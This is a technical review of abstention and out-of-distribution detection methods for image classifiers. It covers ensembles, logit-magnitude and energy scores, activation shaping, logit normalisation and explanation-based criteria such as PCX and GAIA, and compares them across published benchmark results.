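Most of the improvement comes from abstention itself, which requires only a single network. On CIFAR-100, rejecting the least confident 20% of images lowers the single network's risk by 7 percentage points, and using the ensemble lowers it by another 2.6 points. Interpolating between the reported values, the single network would have to reject about 26% of the images to match the ensemble's risk at 20% rejection.

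In relative terms, the ensemble helps most where the single network makes confident errors. On CIFAR-10, the single network's risk hardly changes between 70% coverage (1.4%) and 10% coverage (1.3%). Raising the threshold in this range removes right and wrong predictions in nearly equal proportion, because the remaining errors have about the same confidence as the correct answers. The ensemble's risk continues to fall over the same range, to 0.2%. A plausible explanation is that separately trained networks often make different confident errors, so averaging lowers the confidence of those predictions without changing that of the correct ones.

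The images and the network are small by current standards, and the gain is uneven. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble's advantage almost disappears at 60% coverage (9.8% against 10.0%) and returns at 50%. The thesis contains no explanation for this, and the spread across the five runs is too small to account for it, so it would be unwise to rely much on any single row.

The costs are easier to state:

| Method | Training runs | Copies stored | Passes per image |
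|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | one per random mask |
| Bayesian network (as in Maier and Riess) | 1 | 1, with about twice the parameters | 20 |
| Checkpoints | 1 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 50 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ensemble and checkpoints | 10 | 100 to 500 | 100 to 500 |

Checkpoints give most of the ensemble's benefit for one training run, but they do not reduce the computation needed to classify each input. Rabanser found that ten checkpoints were enough if the system rejects no more than 30% to 50% of its inputs, while systems that reject more needed 25 to 50. The method therefore suits an organisation that finds training expensive and can tolerate slower answers, but not a camera that has to process thirty frames a second on a small chip, which may be unable to run even ten passes per frame.

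Repeated training can also reduce privacy. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about a single person in the data. Each further training run on the same records leaks a little more and uses up part of a fixed allowance. Training ten networks means dividing that allowance among them, which makes each less accurate than a single network trained with all of it. The checkpoints of a single private run use up nothing extra, and Rabanser found that they gave the best abstention results under strict privacy limits.

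## Abstaining when the activations behind a class are weak

Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 4, 1 and 0 for one image and 12, 9 and 8 for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images have the same softmax confidence (0.936), margin and entropy. But a classifier that abstains when the largest logit is small could reject the first image and accept the second. The reasoning is that a large logit comes from strong matches between the image and the patterns the network learned for the class, so a small one may mean that the network recognised little in the image.

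### What makes a logit large

If $\theta_k$ is the angle between the penultimate features *h* and the weight vector of class *k*, the logit is

$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_k + b_k .$$

The weight norm $\|w_k\|$ is the length of the class's weight vector. It is the same for every image but can differ between classes, so a logit of 10 may be ordinary for huskies and unusual for dachshunds. The feature norm $\|h\|$ measures how strongly the last layer's filters responded to the image, and for a given image it is the same for every class. The cosine measures how well the pattern of those responses fits the class, regardless of their strength. A faint image of a husky and a vivid one could have the same cosine with the husky weights but very different feature norms. The bias $b_k$ does not depend on the image.

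Softmax confidence depends partly on the feature norm. With zero biases, halving the norm halves every logit, which turns (12, 9, 8) into (6, 4.5, 4) and lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.736. The softmax discards only a constant added to all the logits, and many trained networks have almost no such constant. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) explains why this was true in its own experiments. The networks started from small weights and training penalised large ones, so the weights from each feature to all the classes summed to almost zero. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) examined 84 public ImageNet networks and found that most produce logits with a mean near zero. Subtracting the mean from the logits in the opening example leaves (2.33, −0.67, −1.67) for both images, so a network whose logits always average near zero could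 not produce both sets of logits.

In such a network, the largest logit measures how far the predicted class is above the average class, whereas softmax confidence depends mostly on the classes closest to the predicted one. For example, two images with five-class logits of (6, 3, −3, −3, −3) and (3.5, −0.875, −0.875, −0.875, −0.875) both get a confidence of 0.95. The first has the larger top logit because three of its classes are much further below the predicted class. The two scores therefore do differ, but by less than the opening example suggests.

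### Measuring the strength

The simplest score is the largest logit itself, $\max_k z_k$. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommended it over softmax confidence for telling known classes from new ones. The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes:

$$E(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is 4.07 for the first image in the opening example and 12.07 for the second. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that low energy means a familiar input. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy, so the two are nearly equal when a prediction is confident. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) found in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that in ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the largest logit averaged 98% of the energy for familiar images and 92% for outliers.

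The feature norm can serve as a score without reference to classes. It is usually the square root of the sum of squared activations, or the sum of their absolute values. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the norm from an earlier block of layers can detect outliers better than the norm from the penultimate layer. Their 2022 preprint describes how to choose the block without real outliers, by making artificial ones from the training images and picking the block whose norm differs most between the training images and the artificial outliers.

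A fourth group of scores looks at where the activation is. Before averaging, a ResNet has an activation $a_j(u)$ for each filter *j* at each position *u*, typically on a grid of 7 by 7. Weighting these by the weights of class *k* gives the class's activation map:

$$M_k(u) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j(u)$$

The average of this map over all positions is $z_k - b_k$, so its total gives no information beyond the logit, but its peak does. Suppose a large husky produces a value of 30 at 20 of the 49 positions and a small one produces the same value at 4 positions, with zero everywhere else. The averages are 12.2 and 2.4, while the peak is 30 for both. A peak score therefore penalizes small objects less, but it is also easier to trigger by accident, since one patch of fur on a rug may be enough.

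Kim and colleagues describe two methods from 2026, Catalyst and DAVIS, that use the maximum and the spread of each filter's map to recover some of the information that averaging removes. Both need a spatial map, so neither applies directly to vision transformers that lack the averaging step.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose that scores like the largest logit detect new kinds of objects mainly through the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones. They call this the familiarity hypothesis. For example, a network trained on dog breeds has filters for muzzles, coats and ears. A teapot activates few of them, so few positive terms enter the sum for any breed, and the largest logit is small.

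Dietterich and Guyer reproduce a plot from Vaze and colleagues, who trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network's features had a much smaller norm for images from the other four classes. Dietterich and Guyer also trained their own network on the same kind of split and counted the activations above 1. There were about ten for images from known classes and about six for images from new classes.

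They then checked whether the missing activations came from the object or from the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that includes the outline of each object, and held out seven others. In each image of a known class, they blurred only the object and recorded how each feature's activation changed. A feature that weakened must have depended on the object. For images of the held-out classes, they compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its usual contribution for the predicted class, and added up the shortfalls.

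For the new object with the smallest top logit, features that indicate the object's presence and have a positive weight fell short by 6.23 in total. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for another 1.11. The other two groups together contributed 0.18. Across all 857 images of new classes, the first group of features explained almost all the variation in the score.

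This is good evidence about what makes the logits small, but the experiment could hardly have found the opposite, because training a network on eight classes does little to produce detectors for anything else. Dietterich and Guyer themselves suggest that familiarity detection may be an inevitable result of learning features only from known classes. They propose to remedy this by teaching the network more features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, training on 80 additional classes raised the largest logit's AUROC for detecting new classes from 0.757 to 0.886. This fits the hypothesis, but also the simpler view that better classifiers are better at detecting new classes. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting new ones across standard small benchmarks.

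Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the feature norm in a related way, as the largest logit of a classifier hidden inside the network. This hidden classifier replaces each positive weight from a layer to the predicted class with +1 and every other weight with −1, so its logit is the sum of the activations with weight +1 minus the sum of those with weight −1. If training has made the network activate exactly the neurons with weight +1, this logit equals the sum of all the activations, which is the norm.

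The norm can overstate the evidence when that condition fails. With signs (+, +, −, −), activations of (3, 2, 0, 0) give a norm of 5 and a hidden logit of 5. Activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) give a norm of 4 but a hidden logit of 0, because the positive and negative terms cancel. Park and colleagues therefore propose a "negative-aware" norm that also increases when more neurons are inactive. In their measurements, familiar images activated fewer neurons than outliers did. This is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's counts, in which new objects had fewer strong activations at every threshold except the lowest.

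Park and colleagues also tested whether the norm depends on meaningful class labels by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of labels. When every image had the same label, the network did not learn to separate CIFAR-10 from other datasets by norm. When the labels were random, the norm separated the training images from outliers, but the separation did not carry over to new CIFAR-10 images. It carried over only if images with the same label had something in common. A large norm thus seems to mean that the network has learned to tell images like the input apart from others. Their theorem does not guarantee that every outlier has a small norm, because it assumes the outlier already has a small hidden logit.

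### When familiar parts mislead

Under the familiarity hypothesis, a cat that shares enough features with huskies will get a large husky logit. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, the new objects that were hardest to detect activated the positive presence features more than the average known object did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes so similar to known ones that the network mistakes one for the other with high confidence.

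Vaze and colleagues chose two sets of 1,000 new classes for networks trained on ImageNet, one unlike the known classes and one similar to them. When Dietterich and Guyer ran a ResNet-34 on these sets, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.818 on the dissimilar classes and 0.732 on the similar ones, compared with 0.785 and 0.718 for softmax confidence. The advantage of magnitude was less than half as large on the similar classes, which people would also find confusing.

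A photograph that contains both a known and an unknown object causes a similar problem. If a husky sits next to a robot vacuum cleaner, the husky activates its usual features and the largest logit is high. The answer "husky" is right for part of the picture, which may be all the user wants. A system that must detect the unknown object has to locate the objects first and score each one separately, as Dietterich and Guyer suggest.

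Small, dim or hidden objects produce the opposite mistake, in which the classifier abstains on an object it knows. Dietterich and Guyer treated their blurred images as an extreme case of a known object behind an obstacle. The AUROC for telling known from new objects was 0.671 with sharp images and 0.540, close to chance, when the known objects were blurred. Park and colleagues cite work on face recognition in which the feature norm measures image quality, which also suggests that a poor image of a known object can produce weak activations.

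Rejecting a blurred image of a train counts as a false alarm on an outlier test, but it may be right in a system that abstains to avoid errors, since a network is more likely to misclassify a blurred train than a sharp one. Rejecting a sharp image of a small husky is harder to justify. The classifier rejects it because the husky covers little of the frame, even though the cosine similarity may be high and the answer correct.

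An attacker can also produce strong activations on purpose, and none of the scores above has a way to distinguish an activation caused by altered pixels from one caused by real fur. The logit is a differentiable function of the pixels, so an attacker can compute which way to change each pixel to raise a class's logit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each moves by 1/255 of the brightness range, which is barely visible, and the logit's average sensitivity to a value is 0.01, the logit rises by about 5.9. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that existing attacks would easily hide new objects in this way, and that attackers might also be able to lower the logits of known objects enough to cause false alarms, but they tested neither prediction. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examines familiarity scores, including softmax confidence,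 under attack.

### Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations

Activation shaping changes the penultimate features before computing the score. The original features can still determine the predicted class, so shaping need not affect accuracy. The first well-known method, ReAct, limits how much any single feature can contribute:

1. Run the network on training images and choose a cap *c* at a high percentile of their activations.
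2. For a new image, replace each activation above *c* by *c*.
3. Compute the logits from the clipped features, and then the energy.

The method relies on the observation that outliers tend to produce very high activations in a few units. Suppose six features all have a weight of 1 for the predicted class. A familiar image activates them at (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and an outlier at (9, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so both have a logit of 12. Capping each activation at 3 leaves the familiar image's logit at 12 and lowers the outlier's to 6.

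This refines the familiarity hypothesis. An outlier may have fewer strong activations than a familiar image but still have one or two extreme ones. Total strength is then misleading, and the spread of activation across the features the class normally uses matters more.

Other methods prune activations or weights instead. ASH sets all activations below a percentile of the image's own activations to zero, and its ASH-S version also scales up the rest. DICE, as Dietterich and Guyer describe it, keeps only the 10% of weights with the largest average contribution to each class. In their tests, it gave little or no improvement over the largest logit. VRA follows ReAct but also cuts off low activations.

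SCALE (2024) keeps all the features and multiplies them by a factor that depends on how concentrated the activation is. Kim and colleagues give the factor as $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations above the } p\text{th percentile}} .$$

With ten activations and *p* = 80, only the top two count in the denominator. For (4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1), the sum is 20 and the top two sum to 7, so *r* is 2.86 and the factor is 17.4. For (8, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the sum is also 20, but the top two sum to 14, so *r* is 1.43 and the factor is 4.2. If both images had a logit of 5 before, the first now has a logit of 87 and the second 21.

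The ratio makes sense only if activations cannot be negative. In a ResNet they never are, because the last step before averaging sets negative values to zero. Vision transformers usually end with LayerNorm, which shifts each feature vector to a mean of zero and rescales it to a fixed spread before applying learned factors. About half of the activations are then negative. These cancel positive activations in the sums, so *r* no longer measures concentration. Kim and colleagues found that on two transformers *r* did not separate outliers from familiar images and could even be larger for the outliers.

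They repair the ratio by using absolute values, then lower *r* in proportion to what they call anti-coherence, the negative share of the total absolute contribution to the predicted class's logit. Two images might both have a logit of 6, one from contributions of +6.5 and −0.5 (anti-coherence 0.07) and the other from +10 and −4 (0.29). The second image has more total activation but less consistent evidence for the class. Outliers had higher anti-coherence on average.

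### Results on novel inputs

Kim and colleagues compared these scores on ten public networks trained on ImageNet, using five datasets of outliers. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for some of the methods. "Absolute SCALE" is their method, with both changes.

| Network | Softmax | Largest logit | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | Absolute SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
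| ResNet-101 | 81.2 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 77.7 | 47.9 | 50.8 | 82.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3 | 73.8 | 57.6 | 80.1 | 26.6 | 64.3 | 86.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 22.9 | 68.3 | 82.9 |
| Swin-B | 79.3 | 72.2 | 64.2 | 81.5 | 23.6 | 63.6 | 83.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8 | 78.1 | 72.8 | 84.9 | 20.4 | 51.2 | 85.1 |
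| DeiT3-B | 83.0 | 81.5 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 84.9 | 20.1 | 66.8 | 86.0 |

The largest logit does better than softmax confidence on the two ResNets and MobileNetV2, and worse on the other seven networks. Those three are the only ones whose penultimate activations are never negative. The split is not between convolutional networks and transformers, because the other seven include two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B1 and ConvNeXt-B. Energy does slightly worse than the largest logit on the first three networks and much worse on most of the other seven.

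Older results on ResNets are therefore a poor guide to how well magnitude works on newer designs. The clearest example is ASH-S, which is among the strongest methods on ResNets but has an AUROC below 30% on five networks, so it usually ranks outliers *above* familiar images there. *CORE* (2026) also reports a collapse on a vision transformer, although only to about chance level, and attributes it to ASH's assumption that most activations are near zero. Kim and colleagues show that outliers have more extreme activations in these networks. A rule that keeps and amplifies only the extremes would then favour outliers, which may explain the reversal.

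The public networks differ in training as well as architecture, so the table cannot show that architecture alone is responsible. Feature norms can differ even between networks with the same architecture. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares the norms of four vision transformers that share an architecture, and reports outliers whose norms violate the assumption behind norm-based detectors such as Park and colleagues' negative-aware norm. It suggests that such detectors may need special training schemes.

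Results also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 89.5 for softmax confidence, 89.6 for the largest logit and 86.2 for SCALE. Shaping the activations made the result worse even though this network's activations are never negative, the kind that shaping suits. Scores also varied widely around these averages. The largest logit scored 99.3 against handwritten digits but 85.0 against CIFAR-100, whose classes look more like those of CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues' own method had the best average, 91.6, but several older methods beat it when CIFAR-100 was the training set. The researchers ran all of these tests themselves, so the newest method's advantage needs independent confirmation.

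An AUROC of 90% still leaves many mistakes at a usable threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, SCALE on ResNet-50 also accepts 39% of outliers, compared with 69% for softmax confidence. On ViT-B/16, SCALE accepts 73% of outliers and softmax confidence accepts 66%.

Some evidence also counts against treating strong activations as a sign that an input is familiar. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates how common a feature vector is among the training images. Such an estimate could rate a perfect image of a cat as abnormal merely because its feature norm is unusually high. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this problem, and greatly improved the detection of inputs very unlike the training data. In that method, the direction of the features was more informative than the norm.

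### Why magnitude ranks ordinary errors badly

When every image belongs to a known class, total activation strength gives little information about which class is correct. Logits of (12, 11.9, 0) show strong activation, but the first two classes are almost tied and the softmax confidence is only 0.525. Logits of (8, 2, 0) are weaker, yet they clearly favor the first class, with a confidence of 0.997. Ranking these predictions by their largest logit would wrongly place the near tie above the clearer prediction.

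Cattelan and Silva compared each score with softmax confidence on their 84 ImageNet networks, using AURC rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. The raw largest logit did not improve on softmax confidence by more than 0.01 on any network. It is therefore a poor replacement for softmax confidence in failure detection, though it may still help when the two are combined.

Dividing the logits by their norm changes the result completely. Cattelan and Silva first subtract the mean $\mu$ of the logits and then compute

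$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \mu)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}} .$$

They chose *p* by testing values, such as the whole numbers up to 10, on 5,000 held-out labelled images. They found that fewer than 500 images were enough for nearly the best result. The table shows the AUROC for failure detection on two networks.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.635 | 0.788 |
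| Softmax confidence | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| Logit margin | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Largest logit after normalisation | 0.874 | 0.855 |

In Galil and colleagues' study, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage with softmax confidence. With the normalised score, it reaches 98% accuracy while answering 55% of the images, with no retraining. VGG16, an older and less accurate network, gains nothing. Of the 84 networks, 58 improved noticeably. For the other 26, softmax confidence was already as good as any alternative tested. After this tuning, the networks' AURC depended almost entirely on their accuracy.

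This seems to contradict the use of magnitude as evidence, since doubling every logit leaves the normalised score unchanged. Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained from normalisation were *underconfident*, putting too much probability on classes that were very unlikely to be correct. Networks with very high softmax confidences tended to rank their errors well. These results disproved their expectation that normalisation would help by correcting overconfidence, which earlier work had linked to the growth of logits during training.

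With 1,000 classes, many small probabilities add up. Consider two images for which all but two of the centred logits are about zero:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two logits | 6 and 1.2 | 10 and 9.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Logit margin | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Normalised score (*p* = 5) | 1.00 | 0.89 |

No other class comes close to the top class for image A, yet its softmax confidence is only 0.29 because the 998 remaining classes together get 71% of the probability. Image B's second class is almost tied with its top class, but its confidence is twice as high. Normalisation reverses this order. It divides each logit by the largest one and raises the ratio to the fifth power, so near-zero logits add almost nothing to the sum and the score mainly reflects the strongest competing classes. On EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together had about twice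 the weight of the second class in the softmax, but about 2% of its weight after normalisation.

Temperature scaling with a small constant has a similar effect, which explains why it and the logit margin helped on many of the same networks. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the underconfidence comes from training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a little probability. Label smoothing was also one of the changes that made Vaze and colleagues' networks better at detecting new classes. If Cattelan and Silva are right, label smoothing could help a network detect new classes but harm its ranking of ordinary errors.

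The two findings are compatible because total strength indicates whether *any* known class fits the image, at least in networks where strength is informative, while relative strength indicates whether the *predicted* class fits better than the others. For the second judgement, the common scale of the logits is mostly unhelpful. However, removing it gives centred logits of (10, 2, 0, …) and (5, 1, 0, …) the same score, so the normalised score cannot detect an image that activates everything weakly but in the usual proportions.

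Cattelan and Silva did test it on degraded images of known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones, without choosing *p* again. At the second of five levels of damage, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. The classifier could regain its original accuracy by abstaining on some images, which left it answering 52.3% of them with softmax confidence and 58.6% with the normalised score.

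## Abstaining when the explanation is unlike those of the predicted class

Two photographs can both get a logit of 10 for "husky" for different reasons. In one, the muzzle and ears may contribute most of it, and in the other, the snow behind the dog. If all their logits match, uncertainty and activation magnitude do not distinguish the two predictions. Explanation similarity depends on how the contributions are distributed, and the classifier abstains when that distribution is unusual for the class it predicted.

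### Making an attribution map

An attribution map divides the credit for a class score among parts of the input. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, makes a map from the activations $a_j(u)$ of each filter *j* at each position *u*:

1. Run the image through the network and take the logit $z_k$ of the predicted class.
2. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the gradient $\partial z_k / \partial a_j(u)$ for every filter and position. It measures how fast the logit would rise if that one activation rose.
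3. Average each filter's gradients over all *N* positions to get one weight per filter:
$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j(u)}$$
4. At each position, multiply the activations by these weights, add up the products, and set negative sums to zero:
$$L(u) = \max\Big(0, \sum_j \alpha_j\, a_j(u)\Big)$$
5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image and display it as a heatmap.

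Suppose an ear filter has a weight of 0.5 and a wheel filter has a weight of −0.2. A position where their activations are 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A position where the activations are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0.

In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer affects the logit only through each filter's average, so the gradient at that layer is $w_{kj}/N$ at every position and for every image. Grad-CAM at that layer is therefore the class activation map $M_k(u)$ divided by *N*, with negative values set to zero. At earlier layers the gradients differ from image to image.

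Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the logit, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time. It splits each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contributed 30, 20 and 10 to its value, they receive 3, 2 and 1. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. At any layer, adding up the relevance of each channel (the output of one filter) over all positions gives one number per channel. Researchers often call the pattern a channel responds to, such as fur or red plumage, a concept.

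### From explanations to a score

The criterion compares a new explanation with a record of normal ones:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Explain each of these predictions as a vector of concept relevances, and divide the vector by its sum.
3. Summarise the vectors of each class, for example by their average $m_k$.
4. For a new image, predict a class *k* and explain that prediction in the same way, which gives a vector *r*.
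5. Compute the similarity between *r* and $m_k$, and abstain if it is below the threshold.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine,

$$s(r, m_k) = \frac{r \cdot m_k}{\|r\|\,\|m_k\|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors have the same proportions and 0 when they have no concept in common. The table applies it to two photographs that the network labels as huskies.

| | Muzzle | Ears | Coat | Snow | Cosine with class pattern |
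|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class pattern | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Image A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Image B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

With any threshold between 0.12 and 0.995, the classifier answers on image A and abstains on image B. Both images could have the same logits, since dividing by the sum removes the overall strength. If image B does show a husky, the classifier discards a correct prediction made for a poor reason.

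An average can misrepresent a class that the network recognises in more than one way, so such a class needs several summaries. Suppose half of the husky photographs are close-ups, where the muzzle has all the relevance, and half are distant shots, where the coat has all of it. The average is (0.5, 0.5). Every normal husky photograph has a cosine of only 0.71 with this average, while an odd image that splits its relevance evenly has a cosine of 1.

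Comparing raw heatmaps is harder because objects appear in different places in different photographs. If a husky fills four positions in the upper left of the 7-by-7 grid in one photograph and four in the lower right in another, the two heatmaps have a cosine similarity of 0, although the network used the same evidence. Averaging many heatmaps produces a blob in the middle for almost any class, so similarity to the average mostly measures whether the object is centred. Aligning the heatmaps first would require finding the object and correcting for its size and pose, which is realistic for scans taken in a standard position but not for snapshots of dogs.

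Concept vectors avoid the problem because a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere. When the husky moves, its ear activations move with it, and their sum hardly changes unless the image border cuts the dog off. However, the sum doesn't record how the parts are arranged, so ears elsewhere in the image count the same as ears on the dog's head.

### Prototypical concept-based explanations

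Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, developed a full version of this criterion called PCX. They treat each channel as a concept, compute its relevance by relevance propagation, and fit a mixture of bell curves to the relevance vectors of each class's training images:

$$p_k(r) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each component *i* stands for one way of recognising the class. Its centre $\mu_i$ serves as a prototype, $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class, and the covariance $\Sigma_i$ describes how the relevances vary around the centre. The score is $\ln p_k(r)$ for the predicted class. Unlike the cosine, it counts a deviation heavily only where the class normally varies little. (Prototype networks build a comparison with stored examples into the classifier itself, whereas PCX works on a network that someone has already trained.)

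The difference $r - \mu_i$ shows why a prediction is unusual. One flamingo photograph had a likelihood slightly below the normal range. Water had 2.0 percentage points more of the relevance than in the nearest prototype, the colour red had 3.0 points less, and feathers were within 0.3 points. A reviewer can see from these differences that the photograph shows a pale flamingo in a lot of water, and accept the label.

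Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX as an outlier detector on three networks trained on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The outliers came from four bird-free collections of scenes, textures and objects. The table shows the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the four collections. "Mahalanobis" is an older method that measures the distance between an image's activations and the class averages.

| Score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
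|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.2 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| Energy | 95.4 | 96.0 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.7 | 90.7 | 82.1 |
| PCX, distance to nearest prototype | 96.9 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.3 | 98.7 | 97.1 |

The explanations clearly help here, but most of their average lead over the energy score comes from EfficientNet, a kind of network where Kim and colleagues also found energy to be weak. On the other two networks the lead is under 3 points. Birds are also a favourable case, because all the known classes share beaks, wings and plumage, and none of the outliers has them. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose classes are more varied, energy did slightly better than PCX on average.

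The likelihood also needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 separate entries, far more than the number of images in a CUB-200 class, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few examples. The plain distance to the nearest prototype needs no covariance matrix and scored only 0.9 points lower on average.

The researchers also compared relevances with average activations. They fitted the mixtures to related ImageNet classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and measured how well each class's mixture separated that class from the related ones. The AUROC on the three architectures was 70.9, 78.8 and 82.8 with relevances, and 55.8, 60.8 and 60.2 with average activations. Relevances ignore channels that are active but don't contribute to the class score, which would explain the gain. However, the test did not isolate images that a network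 had mistaken for a related class, which are the ones that matter for catching errors.

### Disordered attributions

Another approach is to check whether the explanation itself looks disordered, without comparing it with those of a class. In *GAIA*, Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023) observed that Grad-CAM maps look sensible on familiar images but scattered on outliers, and traced this to two peculiarities of the gradients.

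One is the density of non-zero gradients. In the deep layers of a ResNet, many of the gradients $\partial z_k/\partial a_j(u)$ are exactly zero on familiar images, but far fewer are on outliers. The GAIA-Z score is the square root of the sum of the squared shares of non-zero gradients in each channel, and a high score is a reason to abstain. For example, four channels with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1 give a score of 0.24, while four with shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 give 1.66.

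An activation's gradient is zero when every path from it to the logit passes through a switched-off unit, or when the paths cancel exactly. Dense gradients therefore suggest that many units are on. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that familiar images activate fewer neurons than outliers do. Part of GAIA-Z's success may come from this difference in activation and not from anything specific to explanations.

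The other peculiarity is that the channel averages $\alpha_j$, which Grad-CAM uses as weights, take more extreme values on outliers. GAIA-A measures these averages using gradients that combine all classes instead of only the predicted one. It computes them separately for the network's inner layers and its output stage, then divides the inner average by the square root of the output average. On ImageNet, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the inner part alone accepted 57% of outliers, and the division reduced this to 37%.

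The table gives the average AUROC over the test collections, five for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Training data and network | Softmax | ReAct | ASH | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 74.3 | 81.8 | 77.2 | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
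| ImageNet, BiT-S | 79.3 | 86.7 | 93.4 | 86.9 | 91.9 |

The gains on CIFAR are very large, but they depend on the kind of outlier. With the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 97.2 against house numbers but only 73.4 against Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, where softmax confidence scored 77.8. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z scored 97.9 against textures and a modest 84.2 against plants and animals from iNaturalist. Chen and colleagues report poorer results on vision transformers, to which attribution methods of this kind are harder to apply. These results date from 2023 and may not carry over to newer architectures, on which ASH's performance later dropped.

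### Removing the evidence

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) uses the attribution map to choose where to alter the image. It treats a prediction as trustworthy if removing the most important pixels does not change it. The method needs only the trained network, with no training data or record of typical explanations.

They compute the attributions with integrated gradients or a similar method. Integrated gradients fades the image in from black and averages the slope of the logit along the way, so the attribution of pixel value $x_j$ is

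$$A_j = x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

Dividing $A_j$ by $x_j$ gives the average slope, which measures how sensitive the logit is to this value. The program then makes many altered copies of the image. In each copy it sets some values to black, choosing value *j* with a probability proportional to $|A_j/x_j|$. The confidence score is the share of copies that keep the original class.

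Choosing which values to change by attribution matters because an image has many values, and in ImageNet pictures a small fraction of them has nearly all the attribution. Random changes would mostly hit pixels that have little effect on the network's output. Jha and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. The network still labelled it "yawl" after the top 4% of the attribution was removed. When an attacker's sticker changed the label to "banana", removing the most important pixels often restored "yawl", because those pixels lay in the sticker.

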